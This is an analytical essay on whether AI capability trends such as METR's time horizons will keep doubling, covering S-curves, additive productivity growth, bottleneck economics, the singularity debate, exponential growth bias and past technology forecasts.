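All of these figures come from tasks with a definite right answer. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say that those capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update included more open-ended work, such as designing new tests for AI, and METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed tests useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Newer models did better than those of a year earlier, but METR expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish. There could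 therefore be a limit on AI judgement that doesn't show up in the time-horizon trend.

Alexander ranks the Pennsylvania paper first in a list of premature predictions that an S-curve was about to flatten. Another entry is solar power, for which the *World Energy Outlook* wrongly forecast, year after year, that growth in new installations was about to level off. His list is a good warning against treating the present as the likely inflection point, but anyone could make an equally long list of exponentials that people extended too far, starting with Stine's.

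### One S-curve after another

The usual reply to these arguments is Kurzweil's succession of S-curves. Suppose each technology improves performance tenfold before it levels off, and a new one takes off every two years. Performance then grows tenfold every two years, which is a doubling about every seven months. On a log scale, this growth looks like a straight line with slight waves, and it can continue far beyond the ceiling of any single technology. Price also described this pattern and called it escalation.

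When one kind of improvement stalls, the one that replaces it may show up in a different measure. When clock speeds stalled, chip makers could still fit more transistors on each chip, so they built processors with several cores that work side by side. Computers kept getting more powerful, but only programs that could split up their work got the full benefit.

Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about what happens when the supply of new technologies runs out. They multiply k S-curves together, with inflection points spaced evenly at a distance α of at least 2:

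f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here x is time. Before x = 0, the product grows roughly as e^(kx). Between the inflection points, it approximately follows exp(−(α/2) · (k − x/α)²), which keeps rising while its growth rate falls. After the last inflection point, it stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling.

When quantities multiply, their growth rates add. Each technology contributes 1 to the total rate while it is young and almost nothing once it is mature, so the total for k technologies falls from k to k − 1 and eventually to zero. With four technologies and an initial doubling time of 6 months, the doubling time lengthens to 8 months, then 12, then 24, and then the doubling stops.

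Growth from a fixed set of technologies like this can only slow down, so it cannot explain why time horizons went from doubling every seven months to doubling in less than four. The two-part model can, because reasoning contributes nothing until it arrives. New S-curves have to keep starting for growth to stay exponential, let alone speed up, which is the basis of Ge and colleagues' rejoinder that "new breakthroughs are necessary to sustain exponential growth". Reasoning was one such breakthrough, and nobody can predict when the next one will come.

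In the example of tenfold improvements every two years, a breakthrough that arrives two years late leaves performance a factor of ten below the trend but delays every later threshold by only two years. If the breakthrough never comes, the growth ends. This can happen for reasons that have little to do with invention. When the air speed record stopped rising, rockets were already far faster than any jet, but few people had a use for them as transport. AI companies have strong commercial reasons to look for the next method and are trying many at once, which makes a long gap less likely than it was for aircraft, though the timing of the next breakthrough remains uncertain.

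Alexander suggests Lindy's law for trends that nobody understands well enough to model. This is a rule of thumb that a process will probably last about as long again as it already has. He dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, so in 2026 it was seven years old. If the chance of surviving to a given age is inversely proportional to that age, the trend has a 50% chance of lasting another seven years and a 2/(7 + 2) = 22% chance of ending within two.

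The answer depends on what counts as the trend. If reasoning drives current progress, as Ge and colleagues argue, the trend began in September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model. By December 2026 it was a little over two years old, and the same formula gives it a nearly 50% chance of ending within the next two years. Alexander's 22% holds only if the seven years since 2019 are a single trend, in which researchers can be expected to keep finding new methods as the old ones run out.

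## The case that change will be gradual even if the doubling continues

A technology can keep doubling for decades and still change the world slowly. The doubling is usually in an input, such as computing power, while people care about results, such as accurate weather forecasts or higher incomes. If each doubling of the input adds only a fixed amount to the result, exponential growth in the input produces linear growth in the result. Work that the technology can't do and the time people take to adopt it may limit its effects further.

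### When each doubling adds the same amount

Suppose a program's performance P depends on the logarithm of its computing power C:

P = a + b · log₂ C

Here a is the performance at one unit of computing power, and b is the gain from each doubling. If computing power starts at C₀ and doubles every T years, log₂ C equals log₂ C₀ + t/T, and so

P(t) = a + b · log₂ C₀ + (b/T) · t

If a program scores 50 points and gains 3 each time its computing power doubles, yearly doubling will raise its score in a straight line, to 80 after ten years and 110 after twenty. The second 30 points take about a thousand times as much extra computing power as the first 30, and they also cost about a thousand times as much unless computing gets cheaper.

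Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, found this pattern in five fields.

| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power | Share of variation in performance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 rating points | 88% |
| Go | 246 rating points | 49% |
| Temperature three days ahead | error smaller by 0.33°F | 94% |
| Protein structure | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
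| BP's exploratory offshore drilling | success rate up 43 percentage points | 85% |

Chess programs used about 38% more computing power each year from 1957 to 2019. A tenfold increase in computing power is worth 242 rating points, so this growth would add 34 points a year, and the programs gained 37.6. The computing power of the US government's weather forecasters doubled about every 21 months. Their average error for temperatures three days ahead fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017, so 45 years of exponential growth in computing power reduced the error by 2.8°F.

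The evidence is thinner for proteins and oil. The protein result comes from only five systems, two of them versions of DeepMind's AlphaFold, which is too few to separate the effect of computing power from that of better design. The oil result comes from BP alone, because Thompson and colleagues had too little data for ExxonMobil and Total and distrusted Chevron's. It also leaves out a downward trend of 14 points a year as the easy oil ran out. BP's computing power grew about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020, which would have added 11 points a year, not quite enough to offset that decline.

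The chess result is linear only in rating points, and each gain of 242 points multiplies a player's odds by four. Weather is a better example because forecast errors are measured in degrees, where equal steps don't represent repeated multiplication.

Linear progress can also be fast. A chess program needs 763 more rating points to go from scoring 10% against an opponent to scoring 90%, which corresponds to 3.2 tenfold increases in computing power. That takes more than 22 years if computing power grows 38% a year, but would take just over three if it grew tenfold every year.

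### Productivity that adds instead of multiplying

Whole economies may behave similarly. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) found that total factor productivity (TFP) in the United States had grown by a constant amount each year since the Second World War, rather than by the constant percentage economists usually assume. TFP is the part of output that extra labour and equipment do not explain. With TFP set to 1 in 1947, it rose by about 0.0245 a year. That was 2.45% growth at first, but half that rate once TFP had doubled, about 40 years later. The next doubling would take about 80 years.

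Philippon fitted the linear and exponential models to data from 1947 to 1983 and used them to predict 1984 to 2019. Both fitted the earlier years about equally well, but the linear model's predictions were close, while the exponential model's were much too high. In a series of ten-year forecasts he made for 23 countries, the exponential model's errors were 30% to 60% larger than the linear model's.

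When TFP grows linearly, income per person rises by a larger amount each year, because higher productivity encourages firms to invest in more equipment, which raises output further. The percentage growth rate of income still falls towards zero.

*Report likelihood ratios*, a post on LessWrong, measured how strongly the data favour the straight line. The US record since 1954 was about 50 times as probable under the linear model as under the exponential one. But most of this advantage came from growth rates becoming less volatile, which the linear model predicts if shocks stay the same size while TFP rises. Once both models allowed for falling volatility, the ratio dropped to 1.56, so someone who had thought the models equally likely should give the linear one a 61% chance. On British data going back to the Middle Ages, with the same breaks in trend for both models, the exponential fitted far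 better.

In a follow-up paper, *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) gave the linear model a starting weight of only 10%. By 2022 its weight was close to 100%, even when they let volatility change over time. They scored forecasts ten years ahead, where a line and an exponential differ more than after one year. However, successive ten-year forecasts overlap, so one good decade counts several times. They offset some of this by shrinking the weight of the evidence to a quarter. They also concede they could not reject curves milder than an exponential.

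Philippon's finding is limited as a forecast mainly because the slope can change. He puts the last break in the US at around 1930 and links it to the widespread use of electricity. The follow-up, which sets TFP at 1 in 1890, estimates that the yearly increment rose from about 0.02 before the 1930s to about 0.07 by 1950. Neither model predicted that rise. A straight line through the past eighty years therefore shows that computers did not produce another such break, but not whether AI will.

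### Held back by the slowest task

One explanation for the missing break is that computers improved only some of the work an economy needs. For example, a consultant's projects might each require five hours of analysis and five hours of meetings. If AI doubles the speed of the analysis every year but leaves the meetings unchanged, a project takes 5/2ⁿ + 5 hours after n years. The table shows the consultant's output in this case and in one where analysis initially takes nine of the ten hours.

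| Years | Speed of analysis | Output if analysis was half the work | Output if it was nine-tenths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.82 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.60 | 3.08 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.78 | 4.71 |
| 5 | 32 | 1.94 | 7.80 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2.00 | 9.91 |

By the tenth year the AI is a thousand times faster and its speed is still doubling, but the consultant's output has almost stopped growing. That output can at most double if meetings were originally half the work, or rise tenfold if they were a tenth.

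In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones apply this idea to a whole economy. They build on the economist William Baumol, who observed in 1967 that industries with fast productivity growth often shrink as a share of the economy. Their products become cheap, and people spend more of their income on things that remain expensive to produce. Growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

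The size of the limit depends on how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is zero for the consultant because extra analysis cannot replace a meeting. Suppose machines do a share β of all tasks in unlimited quantities, and everyone works on the rest. In the model, with σ below 1, output can then rise to at most

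(1/(1 − β))^(1/(1 − σ))

times what people could produce by doing everything themselves. At σ = 0.2, automating half of all tasks raises output at most 2.4-fold. Automating 90% raises it 18-fold, and automating 99% raises it 316-fold. At 100% there is no limit. Nearly all of the possible gain therefore comes from the last few tasks.

Charles Jones, one of the model's creators, draws the same conclusion about timing. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he argues that growth will accelerate only once machines do the vast majority of these "weak links". Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) notes that he holds this view even though he accepts that AI capabilities will keep growing very rapidly.

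History gives the argument some support. The fastest computer of 2016 did about 180 billion times as many calculations per second as Colossus, the British codebreaking machine of 1943. Speed therefore doubled about every two years, yet economic growth did not accelerate. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* cites research by Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson, who found that uneven innovation across industries had slowed US productivity growth.

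In this model, if machines take over a fixed fraction of the remaining tasks each year, the limit on output grows each year by that fraction divided by (1 − σ). Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) gives Jones's figures as roughly 2% a year and σ = 0.2, which in this simple version means growth of 2.5% a year. If AI raised the 2% to 20%, growth would be about 25%. Faster progress in AI would therefore speed up this growth only if machines took over the remaining tasks faster, not if they only got better at tasks they already do.

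In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) simulate two scenarios. If AI continues the broad pattern of American automation since 1950, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. Both results are preliminary. The economists used ChatGPT's research tool, a step they call "heroic", to find out which tasks machines had taken over in the past.

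Bayesian Investor replies that the elasticity stops mattering once AI has automated the weak links, and that Jones underestimates how general AI will be. The mathematics is right, but the reply assumes AI will be able to do the hardest tasks, which is the point in dispute. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement between the two groups to these bottlenecks.

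Coey (2025) points out in *Beware arguments from cost disease* that AI could also transform broad sectors and greatly raise living standards while overall growth stagnates. The consultant's output barely doubles in ten years, but people who sold only analysis have seen its price collapse. A forecast of modest economic growth is therefore weak evidence that workers in a particular occupation have time to adjust.

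### Workers that can be copied

In these models, people are the scarce input, but a company can copy an AI worker as soon as it has the chips and electricity to run it. If AI can do every task, including physical ones, output becomes proportional to the stock of machines, and Aghion and colleagues obtain a growth rate of

g + sA − δ

where A is the productivity of machines, g its growth rate, s the share of output invested and δ the rate at which machines wear out. Each improvement in A raises the growth rate itself, so growth is faster than exponential. If AI also does all the research and ideas don't become too hard to find, output reaches infinity at a finite date in their model.

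Copying removes only some bottlenecks. Software that can be copied a million times could relieve a shortage of lawyers or programmers, but not a shortage of land, and it could not shorten a clinical trial that has to follow patients for five years. Aghion and colleagues give the example of power stations, whose efficiency has a physical limit however intelligent their designers are. They acknowledge that superintelligent AI might find ways around many such obstacles by speeding up innovation in physical work.

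Some researchers think explosive growth does not require complete automation. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* discusses a calculation by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who still find hyperbolic growth when inputs that can accumulate, such as machines, have diminishing returns. They assume that new knowledge makes up for the diminishing returns, which the think tank disputes.

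### Thorstad's objections to the singularity

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that even AI research would escape these limits. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he criticises the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that its defenders have not supplied it. He does not say that such growth is physically impossible.

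One of his reasons is that good ideas get harder to find. After adjusting for inflation, US regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and chip makers sustained Moore's law only by greatly increasing their research effort. He argues that replacing human researchers with AI would not make the remaining discoveries easier.

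The semiconductor figures are weaker evidence for gradual change than they seem. Chips doubled about 21 times in those 43 years, while research effort grew eighteenfold, or just over four doublings. That is about five doublings of the technology for each doubling of effort, well above the ratio of 1 that Forethought's model requires for an explosion once AI does its own research.

Thorstad also expects bottlenecks in building factories, mining materials and supplying energy, none of which AI could make thousands of times faster overnight. These bottlenecks are a bigger obstacle to a takeoff over weeks than to one over a decade.

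He bases his last objection on the results for chess, Go and weather. The number of transistors in the best chips rose 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He challenged defenders of the singularity to name a measure of performance that had grown exponentially, and said that nobody had done so. METR's time horizons, published the following year, meet his challenge as he worded it, though a task that takes twice as long is not necessarily twice as hard.

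### From invention to everyday use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect gradual change because people and organisations adapt slowly. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* treats invention, innovation (product development) and diffusion (adoption) as separate processes with different speeds. In an example from Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and persuading large numbers of law firms to use the tool is diffusion. In a set of slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides diffusion into early adoption and a later stage in which people adapt to what the technology makes possible. He warns that people cannot tell from tests of models whether products are useful.

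Electricity shows how long this can take. Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power stations in 1882, nearly fifty years before the break that Philippon finds in American productivity. At first, factory owners replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor. The bigger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building.

Delays in adoption make change gradual only if they differ between firms. If every firm used AI that was three years old, the capabilities of the AI in use would still double as fast as those of the newest models, but three years later. If instead the quickest firms adopt a useful product after one year and the slowest after twenty, its effects take 19 years to spread through the economy, even if AI took only a month to cross the threshold for making it.

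The figures for late 2026 mostly look gradual. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey data reported by Fortune in December, although the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 16% of US employees used AI at work daily in the third quarter, while 53% used it at least a few times a year. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026) reported that output per hour grew 2.1% from a year earlier, at the low end of the range of growth rates over the past two years. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%.

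McKinsey's figure is the least informative of these because it counts companies rather than money, so a company whose gains from AI rose tenfold counts the same in both years. The productivity figure is harder to dismiss. If the 16% of employees who use AI daily had each produced 10% more than the year before, that alone would have raised output per hour by about 1.6%, leaving only half a percentage point of growth for everything else. Large recent gains among these workers are therefore unlikely, unless productivity elsewhere was nearly flat or the statistics missed much of the improvement.

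Defenders of doubling-time arguments reply that economic data lag behind the technology. Companies have to retrain staff and reorganise work before they produce more, and doing so can lower measured productivity at first. The early gains would also be hard to detect. If AI added 0.1 percentage points to productivity growth in 2026 and its contribution doubled every year, the first two years' contributions would be lost in normal variation, but the contribution would reach 1.6 points by 2030. If productivity growth were still around 2% that year, it would be strong evidence against such a doubling.

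## Do people and forecasters underestimate exponential growth?

The argument that transformative change can look sudden rests partly on the claim that observers extend recent change in a straight line and so expect too little. Psychologists have studied this tendency, called exponential growth bias, since the 1970s. Most people clearly show it when they guess at numbers, but it is less clear whether it also explains the mistakes of professional technology forecasters.

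### Guessing the next number

In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) gave people five yearly values of a pollution index, such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked them to predict its value five years later. The index grows about 2.7-fold a year, so the right answer is about 22,000. It was not unusual for two-thirds of participants to give less than a tenth of the correct value. Neither experience with growth processes nor instructions about exponential growth improved the estimates.

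People multiplied, as they should, rather than extending a straight line, but by far too little. If the true yearly growth factor is e^b, most behaved roughly as if it were e^(βb), where β is the share of the exponent they took into account. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), put β at about 0.2 for people who saw numbers and 0.04 for those who saw graphs. A β of 0.2 reduces a yearly growth factor of 2.7 to 1.2, which gives a forecast of about 400, whereas a straight line through the last two values would give 613.

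In a 1979 study by Wagenaar and Timmers, people who watched duckweed spread across a pond underestimated its growth, and seeing the pond more often made their forecasts worse. Wagenaar and Timmers had found the same effect with numbers in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (1978), where 128 psychology students saw three, five or seven points from the same curve. Forecasts from students who saw seven points were about a third as high as forecasts from those who saw three. The students seemed to judge growth from the differences between neighbouring values, which are smaller when the points are closer together. Someone who follows every small software release might therefore expect less progress than someone who checks once a year, though the students were extending number series, not judging technology.

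People extrapolate exponential decline better than exponential growth. Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 students falling series such as 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403, and the best quarter of the students predicted about as accurately as the exponential formula. In a falling series, most of the change has already happened by the last number shown, whereas in a rising series most of it is still to come. People may therefore misjudge a price that halves every few months less than a capability that doubles.

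### Savings, debts and a typical level of bias

Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, looked for the bias in American surveys from 1977 and 1983. Interviewers had asked people how much they would repay in total for a $1,000 purchase over 12 monthly instalments, and what interest rate that implied. About 98% of people underestimate the rate in such questions. Households with larger errors borrowed more and saved less, even after Stango and Zinman controlled for many other differences.

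However, the question is a poor test of exponential thinking. A buyer who repays $1,200 pays interest of about 35% a year, but someone who divides $200 by $1,000 will answer 20%. The buyer owes less after each instalment and so borrows only a little over half of the $1,000 on average. This, rather than compounding, accounts for most of the gap.

Levy and Tasoff, in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption* (2016), ran a cleaner test with 569 American adults. They asked, for example, what $100 would be worth after 20 periods at 10% interest. Participants had a week, could use any tools they liked, and earned up to 80 cents for each accurate answer. Levy and Tasoff described each person's belief about the growth of one dollar over T periods at interest rate i as

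(1 + αi)^T + (1 − α)iT

where α measures accuracy. At α = 1 the formula is ordinary compound interest, which turns the $100 into $673. At α = 0 it is simple interest, a straight line that reaches only $300. The median α was 0.53, which gives $375. A third of participants had an α of zero, and only 4% were exactly right.

The table uses this measure to estimate roughly how much surprise the bias could cause for a technology that is at 1% of a threshold and doubles every seven months. It treats each doubling as one period at 100% interest. The experiment used much lower interest rates, so the figures are only a guide.

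| Person | Growth expected over ten doublings | Expected wait for the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate (α = 1) | 1,024 times | 3.9 years |
| Median (α = 0.53) | 75 times | 6.2 years |
| Fully biased (α = 0) | 11 times | 58 years |

(The straight-line forecaster described earlier expected 83 years, because that forecast used the slope at the starting moment instead of the amount that a whole doubling adds.)

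The median participant would be wrong by a little over two years, which would be surprising but not shocking. Premise 3 of the sudden-arrival argument, that observers assume linear growth, describes about a third of these participants well but exaggerates the error for the rest.

### What reduces the error

Education made no measurable difference to the bias in Levy and Tasoff's sample. Poor basic arithmetic didn't explain it either, since three-quarters of participants correctly worked out 4% interest for a single period, and those who failed were no more biased than the rest. The 6% who said they had used an online calculator had a median α of 0.96, though they may have already known they needed one. An interactive graph of compound growth had no effect.

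Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, found that people are poor judges of when they need help with the arithmetic. The amount they would pay for help was almost unrelated to how much it would improve their answers.

Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, asked Americans in March 2020 to recall the coronavirus case numbers of the previous five days. On average, participants guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, underestimating the growth by 46%. So even when people recall exponential growth, they remember it as too linear. A three-sentence warning that cases were doubling every three days reduced the error.

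Lammers and colleagues also told people the current number of cases and the doubling time, and asked for a forecast 15 days ahead. Those who first wrote down four intermediate estimates, three days apart, gave final answers 173% higher than those who estimated only the final number. But Wagenaar's participants in the 1970s did no better when they worked year by year, probably because they had to find the growth factor themselves and repeated the same mistake at every step. Lammers's participants knew the doubling time, so they only had to double a number five times.

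In *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele (2021) asked 227 Swiss university students, none of them in mathematics or science, how many infections a country with 974 would have after 30 days. They gave some students a daily growth rate and others the equivalent doubling time, to test whether the doubling time changed the estimates.

| Growth as described to students | Correct answer | Median answer | Share who answered too low |
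|---|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | 1 million | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubles every 3 days | 1 million | 256,000 | 67% |
| 9% a day | 13,000 | 5,000 | 65% |
| Doubles every 8 days | 13,000 | 15,000 | 41% |

Most of the students knew about the bias. In both groups, more than 80% expected the other participants to answer too low, yet at the faster growth rate most answered too low themselves. They also underestimated how many infections a slower growth rate would prevent, by more than their other answers implied. This error matters for technology forecasts because they depend heavily on the doubling time.

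Doubling times may help because they turn multiplication into counting. The epidemiologist Kucharski recommends them in *Exponentially counterintuitive*, using the example of cases that have just risen from 500 to 1,000 in a week. 8,000 cases sounds distant, but it is only three more doublings away. He also doubts that linear thinking is innate. Some Amazonian villagers and young American children place numbers on a line by their ratios, so that 1 is as far from 2 as 4 is from 8. The children usually switch to equal spacing by second grade.

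### Ordinary and log axes

A log scale should help because it turns exponential growth into a straight line, which people are good at extending. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) found in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* that 521 people extended linear trends accurately but underestimated exponential ones when the data were noisy.

Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of an imaginary epidemic and asked them to predict the number of cases on day 30. Forecasts were lowest when the graph had a linear axis that ran to 10,000, which made the early growth look nearly flat. On log axes, the range of the axis made no difference, and forecasts were close to correct for the slowest-growing epidemic, which grew 31% a day.

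But log scales cause other mistakes. In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023) showed 95 Lithuanian students the same epidemic data on either a linear or a log scale.

| Task | Correct on the ordinary axis | Correct on the log axis |
|---|---|---|
| Read off one day's cases | 86% | 42% |
| Say when cases rose most | 95% | 42% |
| Say which of two countries a third would follow | 60% | 96% |

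When the students forecast a number, they guessed too low on the ordinary axis and too high on the log axis. Computer science students did no better at first than students of foreign languages, but they learned more from a short lesson. The usual log-scale chart of AI time horizons should therefore give people a good sense of the trend, but many will misread how far apart two models are.

### Do experts make the same mistake?

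Professional forecasters have spreadsheets and plenty of time, while Wagenaar's students had 20 or 30 seconds for each series. A spreadsheet removes the arithmetic error, but the forecaster still has to judge whether a trend will continue. When a professional forecast turns out too low, the cause may be the bias or a mistaken judgement that growth was about to slow.

Solar power is the best-known example. In 2010 the central scenario in the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* projected that global solar capacity would grow from about 23 gigawatts at the end of 2009 to about 180 gigawatts in 2024, which is three doublings in 15 years. Capacity passed 180 gigawatts in early 2015, after about five years, and reached roughly 2,200 gigawatts by the end of 2024. Later editions repeated the error because they tended to show annual installations staying near their current level,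 which makes total capacity grow in a straight line.

A fully biased person would draw exactly that, but the agency's modellers were not guessing by eye. They describe their scenarios as projections of where stated policies would lead, not as forecasts. Governments then strengthened their policies, and the price of solar panels fell by about 90% in the 2010s. Those reasons might excuse the errors in one edition, but after a decade of errors in the same direction, the modellers should have changed their assumptions, whatever the original cause.

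Forecasters have also underestimated progress in AI. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid forecasters to predict the best scores on four AI benchmarks for June 2022. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the best AI was getting 6.9% right. The forecasters expected 12.7%, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, they expected 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. Their forecast was slightly too low for a video recognition test and too high for a test of resistance to deliberately misleading images, where they expected 70.4% and the result was 66.6%.

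The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar pattern when it scored its 2022 tournament three years later. The 169 participants were experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. But participants were too optimistic about climate technologies such as cheap green hydrogen, so a general reluctance to expect fast change can't explain both errors.

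Exponential growth bias doesn't obviously explain why these AI forecasts were bad. A percentage score can't keep doubling. The score on MATH rose from 6.9% to 50.3% in under a year, which is nearly three doublings, and one more would have taken it past 100%. The forecasters missed a large jump that came when Google trained a model on mathematical and scientific text, and nobody could have calculated that jump by extending a steady growth rate.

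### An exponential forecast that was too low

Ajeya Cotra's forecast for 2026 is a better test of the psychological explanation, because Cotra reasoned in doublings from the start. On 14 January the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, and at that rate the longest would be somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Recent growth might have been faster, so Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours.

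Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra, who had by then joined METR, warned in March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* against taking such an uncertain figure literally. The results on individual tasks were more persuasive. METR's set had 19 software tasks that it estimated would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four that it solved reliably. Cotra no longer thought it plausible that AI would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of such progress.

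Cotra's new guess was a horizon of more than 100 hours by the end of the year. Cotra had also given a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research in 2026. Other forecasters had called that a little high, but Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence that it now seemed about right again.

If the horizon had doubled every seven months from 12 hours in February, it would have reached about 32 hours in December, so the January median would have been too low even if growth had returned to its old rate. By November GPT-6 Astra had a horizon of about 40 hours, which was well above the January median, exactly at that forecast's 80th percentile, and less than half of the revised guess. The January forecast now looks somewhat low, and the revised one may prove too high.

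Linear thinking cannot explain the January error, because a straight-line forecast would have been much lower than 24 hours. Cotra's growth rate was too low, as was that of Wagenaar's participants, but the participants misread a series whose growth factor was constant. Cotra read the historical rate correctly, and then the horizon grew faster than it had before. Understanding exponentials protects a forecaster from misreading a constant growth rate, but not from missing a change in that rate.

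### Forecasts that were too high

People who confidently extrapolate exponential growth can also expect too much. Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 of computing would match a human brain by about 2023, which was too early. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a $1,600 graphics card released in late 2022, performs about 8 × 10¹³ calculations per second at standard precision. Per $1,000, that is nearly 400 times less than the 2 × 10¹⁶ he predicted, a gap of between eight and nine doublings. The gap narrows to a factor of about 50 if we count the less precise arithmetic that AI programs can use.

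Kurzweil's forecasts about how people would use computers were less accurate. He expected that in 2009 people would write most text by speaking to a computer. In a project that the researcher Stuart Armstrong reported in 2020, volunteers judged more than half of Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019 to be false. Kurzweil had accounted for faster computers but underestimated the work of turning them into products that people wanted.

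People inside the industry overestimated how soon self-driving cars would be in wide use. In 2016 John Zimmer, the president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that self-driving cars would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years, but Lyft sold its self-driving division in 2021. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla's first robotaxi service opened in Austin in 2025, with a handful of cars and an employee in each.

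These forecasters mostly misjudged how safe a self-driving car must be. Suppose a car makes one serious mistake every 10,000 miles, which feels almost perfect to a passenger. American drivers have a police-reported crash roughly once every 500,000 miles, so the car must become 50 times safer to match them. That takes 5.6 doublings, so if safety doubles every two years, anyone who thinks the car is nearly ready will be about 11 years too early.

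Some AI forecasts have also been too high. The *AI 2027* scenario, for example, predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred. Because forecasts have erred in both directions, a writer can make either error look typical by choosing which ones to list.

### What the bias can explain

Exponential growth bias is a good explanation for why people are surprised when they guessed from early figures without a doubling time. It explains less about people who read a chart labelled "doubles every seven months", and very little about forecasters who calculate with the doubling time.

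The bias also doesn't show whether a particular trend is exponential. The experimenters told participants to assume that growth would continue, so a low answer was a mistake. Outside the laboratory, people usually disagree about whether growth will continue. Many real exponential trends flatten into S-curves, so someone who always predicts less growth than a steep trend implies will sometimes be right.

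Schonger and Sele ran their experiment on 25 and 26 March 2020, when Switzerland had about 10,000 confirmed coronavirus cases. Ten more doublings in 30 days would have taken the total to 10 million, more than the country's population. But Switzerland had closed its schools and most shops in mid-March, and a month after the experiment it had about 29,000 cases. A student who corrected perfectly for the bias would have given the right answer for the experiment's imaginary country, but would have overestimated Swiss cases by a factor of about 350 by assuming the same growth rate there.

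The same problem arises when people use the bias to dismiss doubts about AI. If most people would have low expectations whether or not AI keeps doubling, those expectations are not evidence about whether it will. A better response is to show a doubter the doubling time and work through the arithmetic. Someone who then raises their forecast had probably underestimated the compounding. Someone who replies that companies can't keep doubling their spending understands the compounding but disputes that it will last, and settling that question requires data about the technology.

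## Have technologies and computing power doubled at steady rates?

The costs of many technologies have fallen by a roughly constant percentage a year for decades. But most have fallen slowly, and some of the fastest-improving technologies, including computer chips, kept up their pace only because companies put more and more money and research into them. A doubling trend may therefore depend on inputs that cannot keep growing.

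### Moore's law and Wright's law

Two rules compete to describe how technologies get cheaper. In the general form of Moore's law, cost p falls exponentially with time t. In Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 after studying the cost of aircraft, cost falls with x, the total number of units ever made:

Moore's law: p = p₀ · e^(−mt)

Wright's law: p = p₁ · x^(−w)

The constants m and w set how fast the cost falls. Under Wright's law, every doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by the same percentage.

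Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six such rules on 62 technologies. From various past dates, they forecast later costs using the data available at the time, then compared the forecasts with actual costs. Wright's law was the most accurate, although Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, describe it as roughly tied with Moore's law. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that when one of these two laws was far off, the other usually missed in the same direction by a similar amount.

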